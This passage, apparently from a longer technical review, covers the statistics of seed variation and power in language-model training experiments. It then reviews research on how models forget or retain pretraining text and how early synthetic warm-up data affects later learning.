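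n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0276 / 0.0068)² ≈ 130

Each seed takes three runs: one for each passage and one untouched twin.

| Seeds | Full runs | Minimum detectable difference in barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | about 0.09 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 96 | 0.014 |
| 130 | 390 | 0.0068 |

At 9.8 hours per run, the runs in the last row would take about 3,800 hours, or more than five months if done one after another. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes roughly four times as many runs, though fewer when the starting number is very small, because adding seeds also lowers the t values. For example, going from three seeds to six is enough.

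The figure of 130 seeds is imprecise because eight seeds leave the true standard deviation uncertain. Its 95 percent range is roughly 0.018 to 0.056, so the number of seeds needed could be anywhere from about 60 to 540. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* also bases its estimates on few runs, in its case six, and describes them as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They range from 1 seed to 94 depending on the measure. The observed 0.0068 is also mostly noise, so it's better to plan a study around the smallest effect that would matter.

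### What a null result leaves open

A result can fail to reach significance because the effect is negligible or because the measurement is too noisy. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend equivalence testing to tell these cases apart. The researcher first chooses bounds within which an effect would be too small to matter, then tests separately whether the data rule out an effect above the upper bound and an effect below the lower one. If both are ruled out at the 5 percent level, the effect is practically equivalent to zero. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the bounds.

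For Speck and Shepard's difference in barriers, that interval runs from about −0.012 to 0.025. Someone who had decided beforehand that a difference of up to 0.03 was unimportant could therefore conclude that the two passages were equivalent in this respect. The result would be inconclusive with bounds of ±0.015, about a tenth of the average barrier of 0.148 between an altered run and its twin. The formula for paired data in Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*, gives about 30 seeds, or 90 runs, for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within those narrower bounds if the true difference were zero.

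The same calculation changes the interpretation of the apparent forgetting of the passages. For the passage about the invented musician, the early advantage was 0.039 nats and the final estimate was 0.0095. The 90 percent interval for the final estimate, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.005 to 0.024. The models may have forgotten the passage completely or kept about 60 percent of the early effect, but the data are evidence against their having kept all of it.

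For the passage about the real musician, the interval runs from about −0.055 to 0.037. Its upper end is just below the early advantage of 0.044, which is slight evidence against full persistence. The minimum detectable effect of 0.079 was too large to guarantee such a conclusion before the study was run, but the interval also takes the observed result into account. The evidence is weak because this comparison ignores uncertainty in the early advantage.

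A finite number of runs can show that the floor of a persistence curve lies below some limit, but not that it is exactly zero, so the choice of limit matters. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what difference would still support the theory or change a decision. Where theory offers no guidance, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available resources can reliably detect. That is practical, but a study with fewer runs then gets wider bounds, so a finding of "equivalent" may reflect the budget more than the model. It seems better to report the interval whichever limit is used, so that readers can apply their own.

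### Common errors and what it takes to avoid them

Many error bars leave out the variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their Greek models on 1,000 questions, which implied a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points. That figure estimates how much one finished model's score might change with a different set of questions, but not how much it might change if the model were trained with a different seed. Scores from their three seeds spanned 7.7 points. Before trying new seeds, they had spent several weeks interpreting smaller differences as effects of their data and had built five more datasets in response.

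Using more test questions can help to some extent. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) argues that much of the variation between runs on a finite test comes from changes in individual answers, while performance on the whole population of possible questions hardly differs. A larger test would average out that part of the variation. It wouldn't correct for a run like the low-scoring Greek one, whose score on logic problems fell from about 55 to 36 percent.

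For claims about training, each run's results should be averaged into one number, and the error bar should be based on the spread of those averages. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) applies the same principle to pretraining data, where an improvement should exceed the difference that changing the seed produces. This can require many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that 90 percent power would require about 11 seeds per condition for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

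Pooling results across setups can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate variation between seeds. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 54 tokenizers but repeated the training with new seeds for only five, then applied their combined spread to the rest. With two extra seeds per repeated tokenizer, for example, this would add 10 runs instead of 108. The method works only if the other setups vary about as much as the repeated ones. The outliers among the largest Pythia models show that this is not guaranteed.

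Another error is to choose the checkpoint or the measure after seeing the results. In Speck and Shepard's study, choosing freely between step 249 and the end of training would have allowed almost any conclusion about persistence. Preregistration, or recording the planned comparison before seeing the data, requires no extra runs. It doesn't prevent every later change. Speck and Shepard registered a comparison between true and false passages and later described it as one between familiar and unfamiliar subjects, though they disclosed the change and kept the same measure and test.

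An unplanned finding needs confirmation with new seeds. This normally doubles the amount of training, but confirming an early effect can take much less because the new runs can stop early. Repeating the test at step 249 with eight new seeds would take 16 short runs, one for each combination of passage and seed, all following the original learning-rate schedule. Together they would take less than half the training steps of one full run.

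Testing many things also makes false alarms likely. If there are no real effects, 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. Testing a persistence curve at 26 checkpoints carries this risk, although neighbouring checkpoints are too similar to count as 26 independent tests. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* uses the Šidák correction, which tests each of m comparisons at a level of 1 − 0.95^(1/m) so that the chance of any false alarm stays at 5 percent. For its 15 comparisons, this widened the margin of error from about 0.0027 to 0.0043 nats. Keeping 80 percent power under such a correction takes roughly 1.8 times as many runs as a single planned test. The tokenizer researchers chose the Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. It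 usually preserves more power and suits a search for promising leads better than a test of one important claim.

Researchers may also expect too much from pairing runs by seed. If the results for passages A and B have standard deviations s_A and s_B and correlate by r across seeds, the standard deviation s of their difference follows from

s² = s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B

Pairing runs by seed helps when their correlation, r, is high. At step 200, runs with the same seed still had identical weights, so Speck and Shepard could measure a tiny difference between the two passages' losses very precisely. For the barriers at the end of training, the two standard deviations were 0.0161 and 0.0236, and the standard deviation of the paired differences was 0.0276, which implies a correlation of only about 0.07. The likely reason is that the runs had drifted so far apart that they had little in common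 beyond their origin. With a correlation of 0.9, about 24 seeds would have been enough to detect a difference of 0.0068, instead of 130. A small pilot can show roughly how much pairing helps. Measuring sooner after the change may help more, but a question about the finished model may still require the additional runs.

Additional seeds still can't make one text represent a whole class. Speck and Shepard's eight seeds, for example, show only how their two passages differ. If a study uses m pairs of passages and n seeds for each pair, the standard error of the average effect is approximately

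√(σ_T² / m + σ_R² / (mn))

where σ_T is how much the true effect varies between pairs and σ_R is the variation between runs. Adding seeds shrinks only the second term. Suppose that σ_R is 0.0276, as in Speck and Shepard's study, and that σ_T is 0.02, a value chosen for illustration. One pair with eight seeds gives a standard error of 0.022 for the class as a whole. Eight pairs with one seed each need the same 24 runs and give 0.012. Because pairing by seed had gained them so little, Speck and Shepard say that they would spend the same budget on more passages next time.

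With only one seed per pair, the researcher can't tell whether an unusual result comes from the passage or the run. Putting many texts into the same run, as Banaei and colleagues did with thousands of document pairs, saves most of the compute. But random variation in that run can affect all the texts, so a second seed is still needed even with thousands of documents.

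## How quickly particular texts and facts are forgotten

A language model usually retains text from early in training worse than text from late in training. Most of this forgetting comes from later updates, which change the effect of earlier ones. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at every step, also gradually erases old updates, but in a typical run it may remove only about a quarter of an early update.

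### The weights as a running average

AdamW, the most common optimizer for large language models, changes the weights at each step by

θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_{t−1} − η_t u_t

where η_t is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, often 0.1. The symbol u_t stands for the gradient after the optimizer has smoothed it over recent steps and rescaled it for each weight. Wang and Aitchison observed in 2024 that this is a running average in disguise. With α_t = η_t λ and x_t = −u_t/λ, the same step reads

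θ_t = (1 − α_t) θ_{t−1} + α_t x_t

At each step, AdamW shrinks the old weights slightly and adds a small share of the newest update, so the weights are a moving average of past updates. The AdamW timescale, 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, is roughly the number of steps this average covers. At a constant learning rate, an update's share of the average falls to 37 percent of its initial value after that many steps. Dividing the timescale by the total number of steps expresses it as a fraction of training.

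Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use a version that allows for a changing learning rate. Applying the formula over and over turns the finished weights into a sum of all past updates, in which update i has the coefficient

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

The first part, η_i λ, is the update's initial weight. The remaining factors give the share of that weight that remains after decay through the final step, T.

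Consider a run with about 9,300 steps left, roughly as many as Speck and Shepard's models had after training on their one passage. Suppose that the learning rate falls along a cosine curve from 0.0006 to 0.00006 and that the weight decay is 0.1, which are common settings for a model of that size. Bergsma and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their formula. The learning rate averages 0.00033, so

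share surviving decay ≈ exp(−0.1 × 0.00033 × 9,300) = exp(−0.307) ≈ 0.74

About 74 percent of the early update's direct contribution remains in the final weights. Its coefficient is about seven times that of the last update, because the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak by the end of training.

If the effect on behaviour shrank only as fast as the direct contribution, Speck and Shepard's early advantage of 0.039 nats for the invented musician would fall only to about 0.029, which is above the entire 90 percent interval for their final estimate. So in a run with these settings, later updates must cause most of the fading.

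Later updates can cancel an early one. Without weight decay, each step multiplies a small difference between two runs by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature (with AdamW, the curvature after the optimizer's rescaling). Weight decay λ changes this factor to 1 − η(h + λ). In the earlier example, 74 percent of the difference still survives where h is close to zero. Where h is 1, or ten times the weight decay, only exp(−0.307 × 11), or about 3 percent, survives. An early update therefore disappears quickly if it affects predictions on a lot of other text, and may survive if it affects predictions on little other text.

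An early change can also remain in the weights but stop being useful. The best weights for a particular batch depend on the rest of the model, so they shift as the model changes, which Bergsma and colleagues call minimizer drift. For example, an update might make a name more likely by strengthening one internal feature. If later training put that feature to another use, the update would no longer help with the name. Early text is the most exposed to drift because the model changes the most after training on it.

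### Scoring a finished model on its own training data

To see which text a model has retained, Bergsma and colleagues go back through the training batches in order and measure the finished model's loss on each. The result is the training re-evaluation curve,

L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

where B_t is the batch from step t and θ_T stands for the finished weights. The batches are random samples of the same data, so once the curve is smoothed, its ups and downs reflect when the model met a batch and not what was in it. A completely forgotten batch gets about the same loss as unseen text. The curve is thus one slice of the memorisation measure of Lesci and colleagues, with the checkpoint fixed at the end of training.

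Bergsma and colleagues computed about 600 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. Typically, the loss on early batches is close to the loss on unseen text, and the curve reaches its minimum later in training. The batches at the minimum are the best retained, and they often come before the last batches. Runs whose AdamW timescale was the same fraction of training had curves of nearly the same shape, whether the researchers changed the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. A longer timescale moved the minimum earlier.

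They predict the shape, on a scale where 1 means no better than unseen text, with

predicted curve = 1 − c^p · t^m

Here c is the rescaled coefficient from the running average, and t now means the share of training completed, from 0 to 1. The exponent p is fixed at 0.5. The second factor, t^m, is an empirical allowance for drift, and early batches lose more of their effect when m is larger. When the learning rate falls to zero, c is near zero for the last updates. The first updates have a larger c, but they have lost their usefulness, so t^m reduces their weight.

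Suppose that the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero and the timescale is 0.3 of the run, as it was for several of these models. Ignoring the warm-up, the formula puts the best-retained data here:

| Drift exponent m (chosen for illustration) | Best-retained point in training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no drift) | 45% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 91% |

Bergsma and colleagues used only their smallest models to estimate how m depends on the timescale and on the number of training tokens per parameter. The resulting predictions matched the shapes of the curves for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters, with a correlation of about 0.98.

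One comparison isolates the second factor, t^m. Two models with 3.9 billion parameters were trained on the same data with the same settings, so their coefficients were identical. One started from random weights and the other from a checkpoint that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. Their curves had different shapes, and the formula predicted both once t included the earlier training. The t^m factor therefore represents something other than weight decay.

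A low point on the curve might also be a good place to put valuable data. To test this, the researchers trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each. Every model received the same 5 billion tokens of a code-heavy mixture in a different tenth of training. They repeated the test with three learning-rate schedules, and each time the model that received the mixture where the curve was lowest had the lowest loss on new code-heavy text.

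The most informative schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of training. The best place for good data was before the cut, because the updates afterwards were so small that the model learned little from each batch. The final stretch can look like the best place because the ordinary training loss falls steeply after such a cut.

The same problem may explain a puzzling result from Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of models. Its developers trained two sizes on sets of mathematics problems at the very end of training. The 8-billion-parameter model improved greatly on a test of school mathematics, but the 405-billion-parameter model didn't. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase lasted 40 million tokens, or about three steps, while its learning rate fell from an already tiny value to zero. They didn't retrain the model to test this explanation,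 and the larger model may also have had less left to learn from such problems.

The curves are useful for ranking positions within one run, but not for comparing runs with different settings. In a further test, the researchers continued training a finished 3.9-billion-parameter model on 18 billion tokens. Placing a block of mathematical text halfway through worked better than placing it at the end for all three learning rates they tried. At the highest rate, however, even the halfway placement left the model worse at mathematical text than before. The placement tests measured performance on new text of the same kind, not memory of the particular documents.

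In theory, a developer could choose a learning-rate schedule that makes retention equal across the run. The rate would have to fall very steeply to offset the drift, and such schedules produced worse models in earlier work. Some forgetting seems useful, since early updates come from a model that is still bad at predicting text.

These findings appear to conflict with a 2023 analysis of the Pythia models, in which Biderman and colleagues reported that the order of training data had little effect on which sequences a model could recite word for word. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that exact recitation is too coarse a measure to detect differences in retention. That seems plausible, because a passage can become noticeably easier for a model to predict long before the model can recite it. In addition, many of the sequences that models can recite are boilerplate, such as software licences, which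 recur throughout the data, so the position of any one copy would hardly matter.

### The same text in different quarters of training

A more direct test is to move the same text to different points in training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. All six had the same set of texts inserted into their training data, including book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies and test questions. Four models each received the texts in a different quarter of training, one received them in the first half, and one received them in the second half.

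The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Texts with zero copies served as controls because they came from the same sources as the others. Together, the copies made up 0.08 percent of the training data.

The model that received the texts only in the first quarter of the run had not memorized them by the end. A seventh model received the same copies spread over the whole run, and it had memorized less than the model that received them in the last quarter. In tests every 2,000 steps, memorization of passages with 256 copies rose until the copies stopped, then fell.

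If each update's direct contribution to the final weights decided what a model remembers, the ranking would be reversed, with the first-quarter text remembered best. Wei and colleagues trained for 48,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that, after a warm-up, fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004 along a cosine curve. If the decay works as in AdamW, between 37 and 53 percent of a first-quarter update made after the warm-up survives to the end of training. Its coefficient in the final weights is still 1.6 to 4.8 times that of a last-quarter update, because the learning rate was so much higher in the first quarter.

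The first-quarter model also trained for 36,000 more steps after its insertions than the last-quarter model did. The intermediate tests suggest that this matters a great deal, because memorization declined in every run where training continued after the insertions. They don't show that a passage from the first quarter is forgotten faster than one from the third quarter over the same number of steps. That comparison would have to account for differences in learning rate and peak memorization.

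Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training, so that the model has time to forget it. Their results are discouraging for anyone who wants early text to last, since even 256 exact copies in the first quarter of training weren't enough. But they describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized. A model that can't complete a passage may still relearn it unusually quickly.

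### Forgetting curves from a shared training run

Answering one question with six full runs takes a lot of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead fitted ten experiments into one run by retraining OLMo 2 1B from the start for 100,000 steps, on 210 billion tokens, with 1.8 percent of the data changed. For comparison, they took the released model's checkpoint at step 90,000 and gave it the same final reduction in learning rate. The two models performed almost equally well overall, with 55.2 and 55.5 percent accuracy on questions not used in the experiments.

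Sharing a run is only valid if the experiments don't affect each other's results. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took an existing checkpoint and trained it briefly on the data from one experiment at a time, at a high concentration of about 1 percent. After each of these short runs they measured the outcomes of all the experiments, which gave a table with the entries

D_ij = outcome of experiment i after training on the data of experiment j − outcome of experiment i without either

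Large values off the diagonal would mean that one experiment interferes with another. The researchers first tried the method on common benchmarks and found the overlap they expected. Training on the answers to a set of easy science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference among their own ten experiments, though the method didn't suit one of them, which was about reciting text the model had never seen. A short run could still miss an interaction that builds up slowly over a full one.

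In the experiment on forgetting, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced the whole batch at nine points, from step 10,001 to step 90,001, with other text from the same source. The loss on an inserted batch dropped sharply, but reached its lowest point only about 25 steps after the model had trained on it. They suspect that the delay comes from the optimizer's momentum, which spreads each gradient over the following steps. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, about 93 percent of a gradient's contribution has arrived after 25 steps, which is consistent with their explanation. Because of this delay, the first measurement after the exposure may come before the peak, so a persistence curve shouldn't start there.

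After that low point, the loss rose again, quickly at first and then slowly, until it was indistinguishable in these plots from the loss of the twin that had never trained on the batch. Any remaining effect may have been too small to see in the plots. Banaei and colleagues could still measure the effect of a single exposure by averaging over thousands of documents, although their training continued for far fewer steps.

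The effect lasted longer for text that was repeated more often. In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted test questions with their answers early in training, between about 30 and 60 billion tokens, and then tracked the model's advantage on those questions over the remaining 150 billion. Most of the advantage faded, but for questions that had appeared 144 times, a statistically significant advantage remained at the end. This would be a candidate for imprinting if it had levelled off.

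A significant difference also remained for questions that had appeared only 4 times, but not for those that had appeared 12 or 36 times. Fewer repetitions should not have a longer-lasting effect, and Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty to begin with. If so, this could also explain part of the effect at 144 repetitions. An earlier study of contamination by Bordt and other colleagues also found a remaining effect at 144 repetitions, which makes the effect more credible, but that study used the same questions and may have the same flaw.

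A third experiment measured how much text it takes to keep a fact in a model. Bordt and Pawelczyk wrote questions about four invented texts, one of them about a Martian government, and had a language model rewrite each text 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a program checked the probability that the model being trained assigned to the right answers. The program added more rewritten texts to the next stretch of training if the probability was below a slowly rising target, and fewer if it was above.

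The program kept the probability near the target, though with a lot of noise, and the finished model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly. This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million for each text. The program never stopped adding text, and used between 0.1 and 0.8 million tokens per 1,000 steps. Some of these tokens replaced what the model had forgotten and some went toward meeting the rising target, but the design can't separate the two. A version with a constant target would measure how many tokens are needed just to prevent forgetting.

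### Repetition and the size of the corpus

Wei and colleagues also trained models in which the copies were spread over the whole run. To test what these models had retained, they asked how well the loss separated inserted passages from similar passages that they had left out. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen left-out one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the scores for passages from little-read books, after training on 500 billion tokens:

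| Copies in training | 1B model | 8B model | 8B model trained without the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The last column is for a model that never trained on any of the passages, so it shows how far the score can stray from 0.5 by chance. A single copy made no difference distinguishable from this noise. The larger model needed a quarter as many copies as the smaller one to reach about the same scores.

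Repeating a text in the training data increases the number of exposures and also makes the last exposure more recent. A single copy placed at random falls, on average, halfway through the run. With 16 copies placed at random, the last one falls, on average, only 6 percent of the run before the end. A text that appears often may therefore be well remembered partly because its last copy came late in training.

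Recency alone can't explain the scores, however, unless the effect of a copy lasts quite a long time. If it vanished completely within 3,000 steps, only about 18 percent of the passages with 16 copies would still have had any effect at the end of the 500-billion-token runs, which lasted 238,500 steps. Even if the model recognized all of those passages perfectly, the score could not have exceeded 0.59. To reach the 8B model's 0.732, at least some effects must have lasted about 9,000 steps, or 19 billion tokens. Chance variation in the scores could lower this to perhaps 7,000 steps. The true duration is probably longer, because the model is unlikely to have recognized every recently seen passage perfectly.

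A model remembers each text less well when the training corpus is larger. Wei and colleagues compared 8B models trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with the same copies inserted in each corpus. On nearly all their tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. The copies were five times as far apart, which gave the model more time to forget between them, and the last copy was on average five times as far from the end of training. Bergsma and colleagues found a similar effect for ordinary training text. With more training tokens per parameter, the valley in their curve became shallower, so even the best-retained batches had less of an advantage over unseen text.

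The number of copies of a text is a poor measure of dose by itself, because the size of the corpus also matters. A model may clearly remember a text that appears 16 times in a small corpus but show no detectable memory of it when the corpus is a hundred times larger. Keeping the number of copies the same is therefore not enough to carry a result over from a run of 100 billion tokens to one of several trillion.

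The apparent threshold also depends on the test. When Wei and colleagues trained an 8B model on the smaller corpus, its loss on Wikipedia passages was detectably lower after 4 copies, but its ability to recite them was detectable only after 16. On a forgetting curve, the same gap would make recitation appear to vanish while the loss still showed an effect.

Remembering a text is different from remembering the facts in it. Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies that a language model had reworded for every repetition. Given only a person's name, an 8B model was better at picking out details such as a birthplace if it had trained on reworded biographies rather than exact copies. Given the whole biography with one detail missing, it did better after training on exact copies, with 100 percent accuracy against 89 percent. Models trained on reworded test questions answered the original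 questions no better than chance. The six timing runs used exact copies, so they don't show whether models would forget facts more slowly after learning them from varied wording.

### Training on the web in chronological order

Developers normally shuffle their data, so text from every year appears throughout training. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (2026), Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues instead trained a model with 6 billion parameters on web pages in the order a crawler collected them, from 2018 to 2025. They compared it with a model of the same size trained on shuffled pages. Both models trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and did about equally well on general tests by the end.

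To test what the models knew about each year, Fabre and colleagues built a set of 7,167 questions whose answers change over time. One question is about the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets basketball team, who was James Borrego in 2019 and Charles Lee in 2024. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are mostly right answers for other years, so answering reliably requires knowing when each person held the job.

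The chronological model was saved after each year of data, and each saved version did best on the year just before its data ended. Later versions did relatively worse on older years. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance for 2024, although its data included pages from that year. Other openly available models showed a similar decline for recent years.

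The shuffled model probably lags because recent facts appear less often in the training data. A fact from 2020 appears repeatedly in later crawls, while a fact from 2024 can appear only in the last few. Chronological order partly makes up for this by putting those few appearances near the end of training, but how often a fact appears still matters. On questions about 2024 without answer options, the final chronological model scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half.

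Fabre and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair. They had trained the shuffled model before the project began, on data covering only 2020 to 2024. The chronological model was also trained on data from 2025, which includes pages about 2024 and so should help it with the questions on which it looked best. But the versions of the chronological model saved after earlier years weren't trained on any 2025 pages, and they showed the same peak near the end of their data. The peak therefore doesn't depend on the extra year, though the size of the final model's lead might.

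The training schedule probably sharpened the peaks too. Before testing each version, Fabre and colleagues trained it on pages from its final year for 30,000 steps with a falling learning rate. This stage used about 126 billion tokens, or 40 percent of a year's data.

Training a model on web data in chronological order could help it with recent questions, apart from any memory of particular facts, because training ends on pages that resemble recent text in many ways. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that the wording, topics and document lengths of web data have drifted steadily over the years. Models predict text less well the further it is in time from their training data, and the drop is larger for newer text than for older text.

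The decline on older years may also differ from the forgetting of a book passage. When a team changes its coach, later pages name the new one. The model may still store the old name but answer with the new one, even when the question specifies the year. In the other experiments, models forgot passages that no later text contradicted. To separate forgetting from interference by newer answers, researchers could test the chronological model on facts that appeared only in the 2018 pages and never changed, such as the result of a minor election, and compare the results with those for similar facts that appeared only in the 2024 pages.

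## When early data changes what a model can learn later

Early training can change how easily a model learns something else later, even if the model forgets the wording of the early text. Researchers can study this with pre-pretraining, the brief warm-up on artificial data. The warm-up contains no facts or prose, so any later advantage can't come from remembered sentences.

### A warm-up on push and pop

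Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, used a simulated stack, a memory that works like a pile of plates. "Push A" puts A on top of the pile, and "pop" removes whatever is on top. The model reads a series of operations and then has to list what remains, from the top down:

push A, push B, pop, push C → C, A

The pop removes B, which was on top at that moment. The actual examples had 128 operations on arbitrary symbols, and only the final list counted towards the loss.

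Shinnick and colleagues warmed up models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on 320,000 of these examples, then trained the smaller models on 2.69 billion tokens of educational web pages and the larger ones on 7.2 billion. The operations in the warm-up came to about 41 million tokens, or 1.5 percent of the smaller models' web text and 0.6 percent of the larger models'. Comparison models trained on the same web text without the warm-up. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on up to 20,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets, whose questions take several steps to answer. For example, to name the country where a film's director was born, a model must first identify the director.

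They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the words in the model's answer that are right) with recall R (the share of the right answer's words that the model gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that answers "Curie" when the right answer is "Marie Curie" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67, or 67 on the 0-to-100 scale used here. With the warm-up, the smaller model's F1 rose from 38.1 to 42.0 on MuSiQue, from 41.3 to 43.5 on HotpotQA, and from 50.4 to 51.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The gains appeared mainly on questions where each step depends on the one before, with no consistent benefit on questions that compare two independent facts.

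Despite these gains, the loss on web text was about the same with and without the warm-up for the smaller model, and slightly worse with it for the larger one, so a developer who judged the warm-up by this loss alone would have dropped it.

The smaller model's scores are averages over three pretraining seeds with three fine-tuning runs each. The larger model had only one pretraining seed, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text gives three for both sizes. The larger model's scores rose on MuSiQue and HotpotQA and hardly changed on 2WikiMultihopQA, but gains from one seed are weak evidence.

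A cleaner test used a chain of ten symbols. The model read the chain's links in random order and had to name the symbol one to four places after a given one. Small four-layer models with the warm-up learned to do this almost perfectly. After 100,000 fine-tuning steps, models trained only on language still couldn't reliably name the symbol four places ahead.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, did find an effect on the loss. Its models first trained on 2.1 million tokens of simple symbol exercises, such as removing duplicates from a list, and then reached the same loss on web text with 55 percent of the usual data. They trained on only about 5 tokens of web text per parameter, whereas the later study's models trained on 20, with settings tuned for the model without a warm-up. The advantage in loss may therefore shrink with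 longer or better-tuned training, though the earlier study still found gains in models with 1.3 billion parameters.

### What the controls rule out

To test whether any practice with symbols would help, Shinnick and colleagues kept the same operations but replaced the stack with a queue, where a pop removes the oldest item. The right answer in the example then becomes B, C. Models warmed up on the queue reached about the same loss on web text, but on the multi-hop questions they did worse than models with no warm-up. So neither the amount of extra training nor the look of the data can explain the gains.

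A queue may be an easier exercise. After ten successful pops, the model can skip the first ten items and copy the rest, so it only has to count. A stack requires it to match each pop with a particular push, much as a closing bracket matches an opening one. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues had hypothesised that an artificial language helps when it captures the dependency structures of natural language and stays within what the model can compute. The stack result fits that hypothesis, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why training on a queue would be worse than skipping that training.

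In another variant, the operations followed the rules of a stack but the final list was in random order. This variant worked nearly as well as the original on two of the three datasets and a little worse on MuSiQue, so most of the benefit seems to come from working out which symbols remain. The result weakens the paper's more general claim that close variants of the task don't produce the same benefits.

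A warm-up could also help by bringing the weights to a convenient size. Shinnick and colleagues took the weights after the warm-up and either shuffled the numbers within each block of weights or redrew them at random with the same mean and variance. On the chain task, both versions learned somewhat better than a model with ordinary random weights, but much worse than the intact model. So the size of the weights explains part of the benefit, but their arrangement explains more. However, these models had no language training between the warm-up and the chain task. Jiang and colleagues also found that shuffling the weights caused a steep drop in performance, again on artificial tasks. Neither experiment shows how much of the gain on real questions comes from the size of the weights.

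Some of what a model retains from a warm-up may even hinder later training. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the warmed-up feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and reset the rest to random values, the model needed 42 percent of the usual web text, compared with 55 percent when they kept all the warmed-up weights.

### The same exercise before, during and after language training

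For the smaller model, Shinnick and colleagues placed the same block of stack training at the start of language training, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The block gave the largest average gain at the start, smaller gains in the middle positions, and none at the end. The paper describes the middle positions as "mixed" with language, but each was a single uninterrupted block, so scattering the exercises among the web pages might work differently.

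The late blocks need a closer look, because their effect depended heavily on the learning rate:

| Stack training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Before language | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| After language, same learning rate as the warm-up | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |
| After language, a third of that rate | 36.0 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| After language, a tenth of that rate | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

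Late stack training at the full learning rate badly damaged the model. Lower rates did less damage, and the scores approached those of the model with no stack training. A learning rate of zero would have reproduced those scores exactly, so the best late run may just be the one that changed the model least. Without that run's score on the stack task, we can't tell whether the model learned the task and gained nothing from it or hardly learned it.

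The middle positions are more informative because the web text that followed could repair such damage, but a later block also left less text to repair it. Adding more language training after the final block would help separate the two effects. For now, the results are good evidence that this exercise works best at the start under this procedure, but weaker evidence that a model can't benefit from learning it late.

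To see whether the benefit faded, Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in language training. The models with the warm-up were ahead at every checkpoint, up to the full 2.69 billion tokens. That is much longer than the warm-up, but Olmo 3's first training stage was about 2,200 times as long as this language training. Showing that the advantage levels off, as imprinting requires, would take much longer runs. Shinnick and colleagues, who trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, point to a related study by Cheng and colleagues that used about 400, with a different kind of artificial data.

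### Equal scores, unequal durability

Early exposure can also affect how well a model keeps a skill. In a durability test, researchers take models that perform the skill equally well, train them all on something else, and measure how much of the skill each one keeps.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text. They then trained the models on a collection of texts about music, and finally on 200 million tokens about chemistry. For some models, they also included music texts in the pretraining data, varying the amount, λ, from none to one full pass through the collection.

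In the second stage, every model trained on the music texts until its loss on unseen music text stopped improving. By then, λ made almost no difference to that loss. But after the chemistry training, models with a larger λ had a lower loss on music. Since the models had been nearly equal before the chemistry training, the difference must come from how much they forgot during it. The pattern held for music collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens, the largest of which made up only about 3 percent of the pretraining text.

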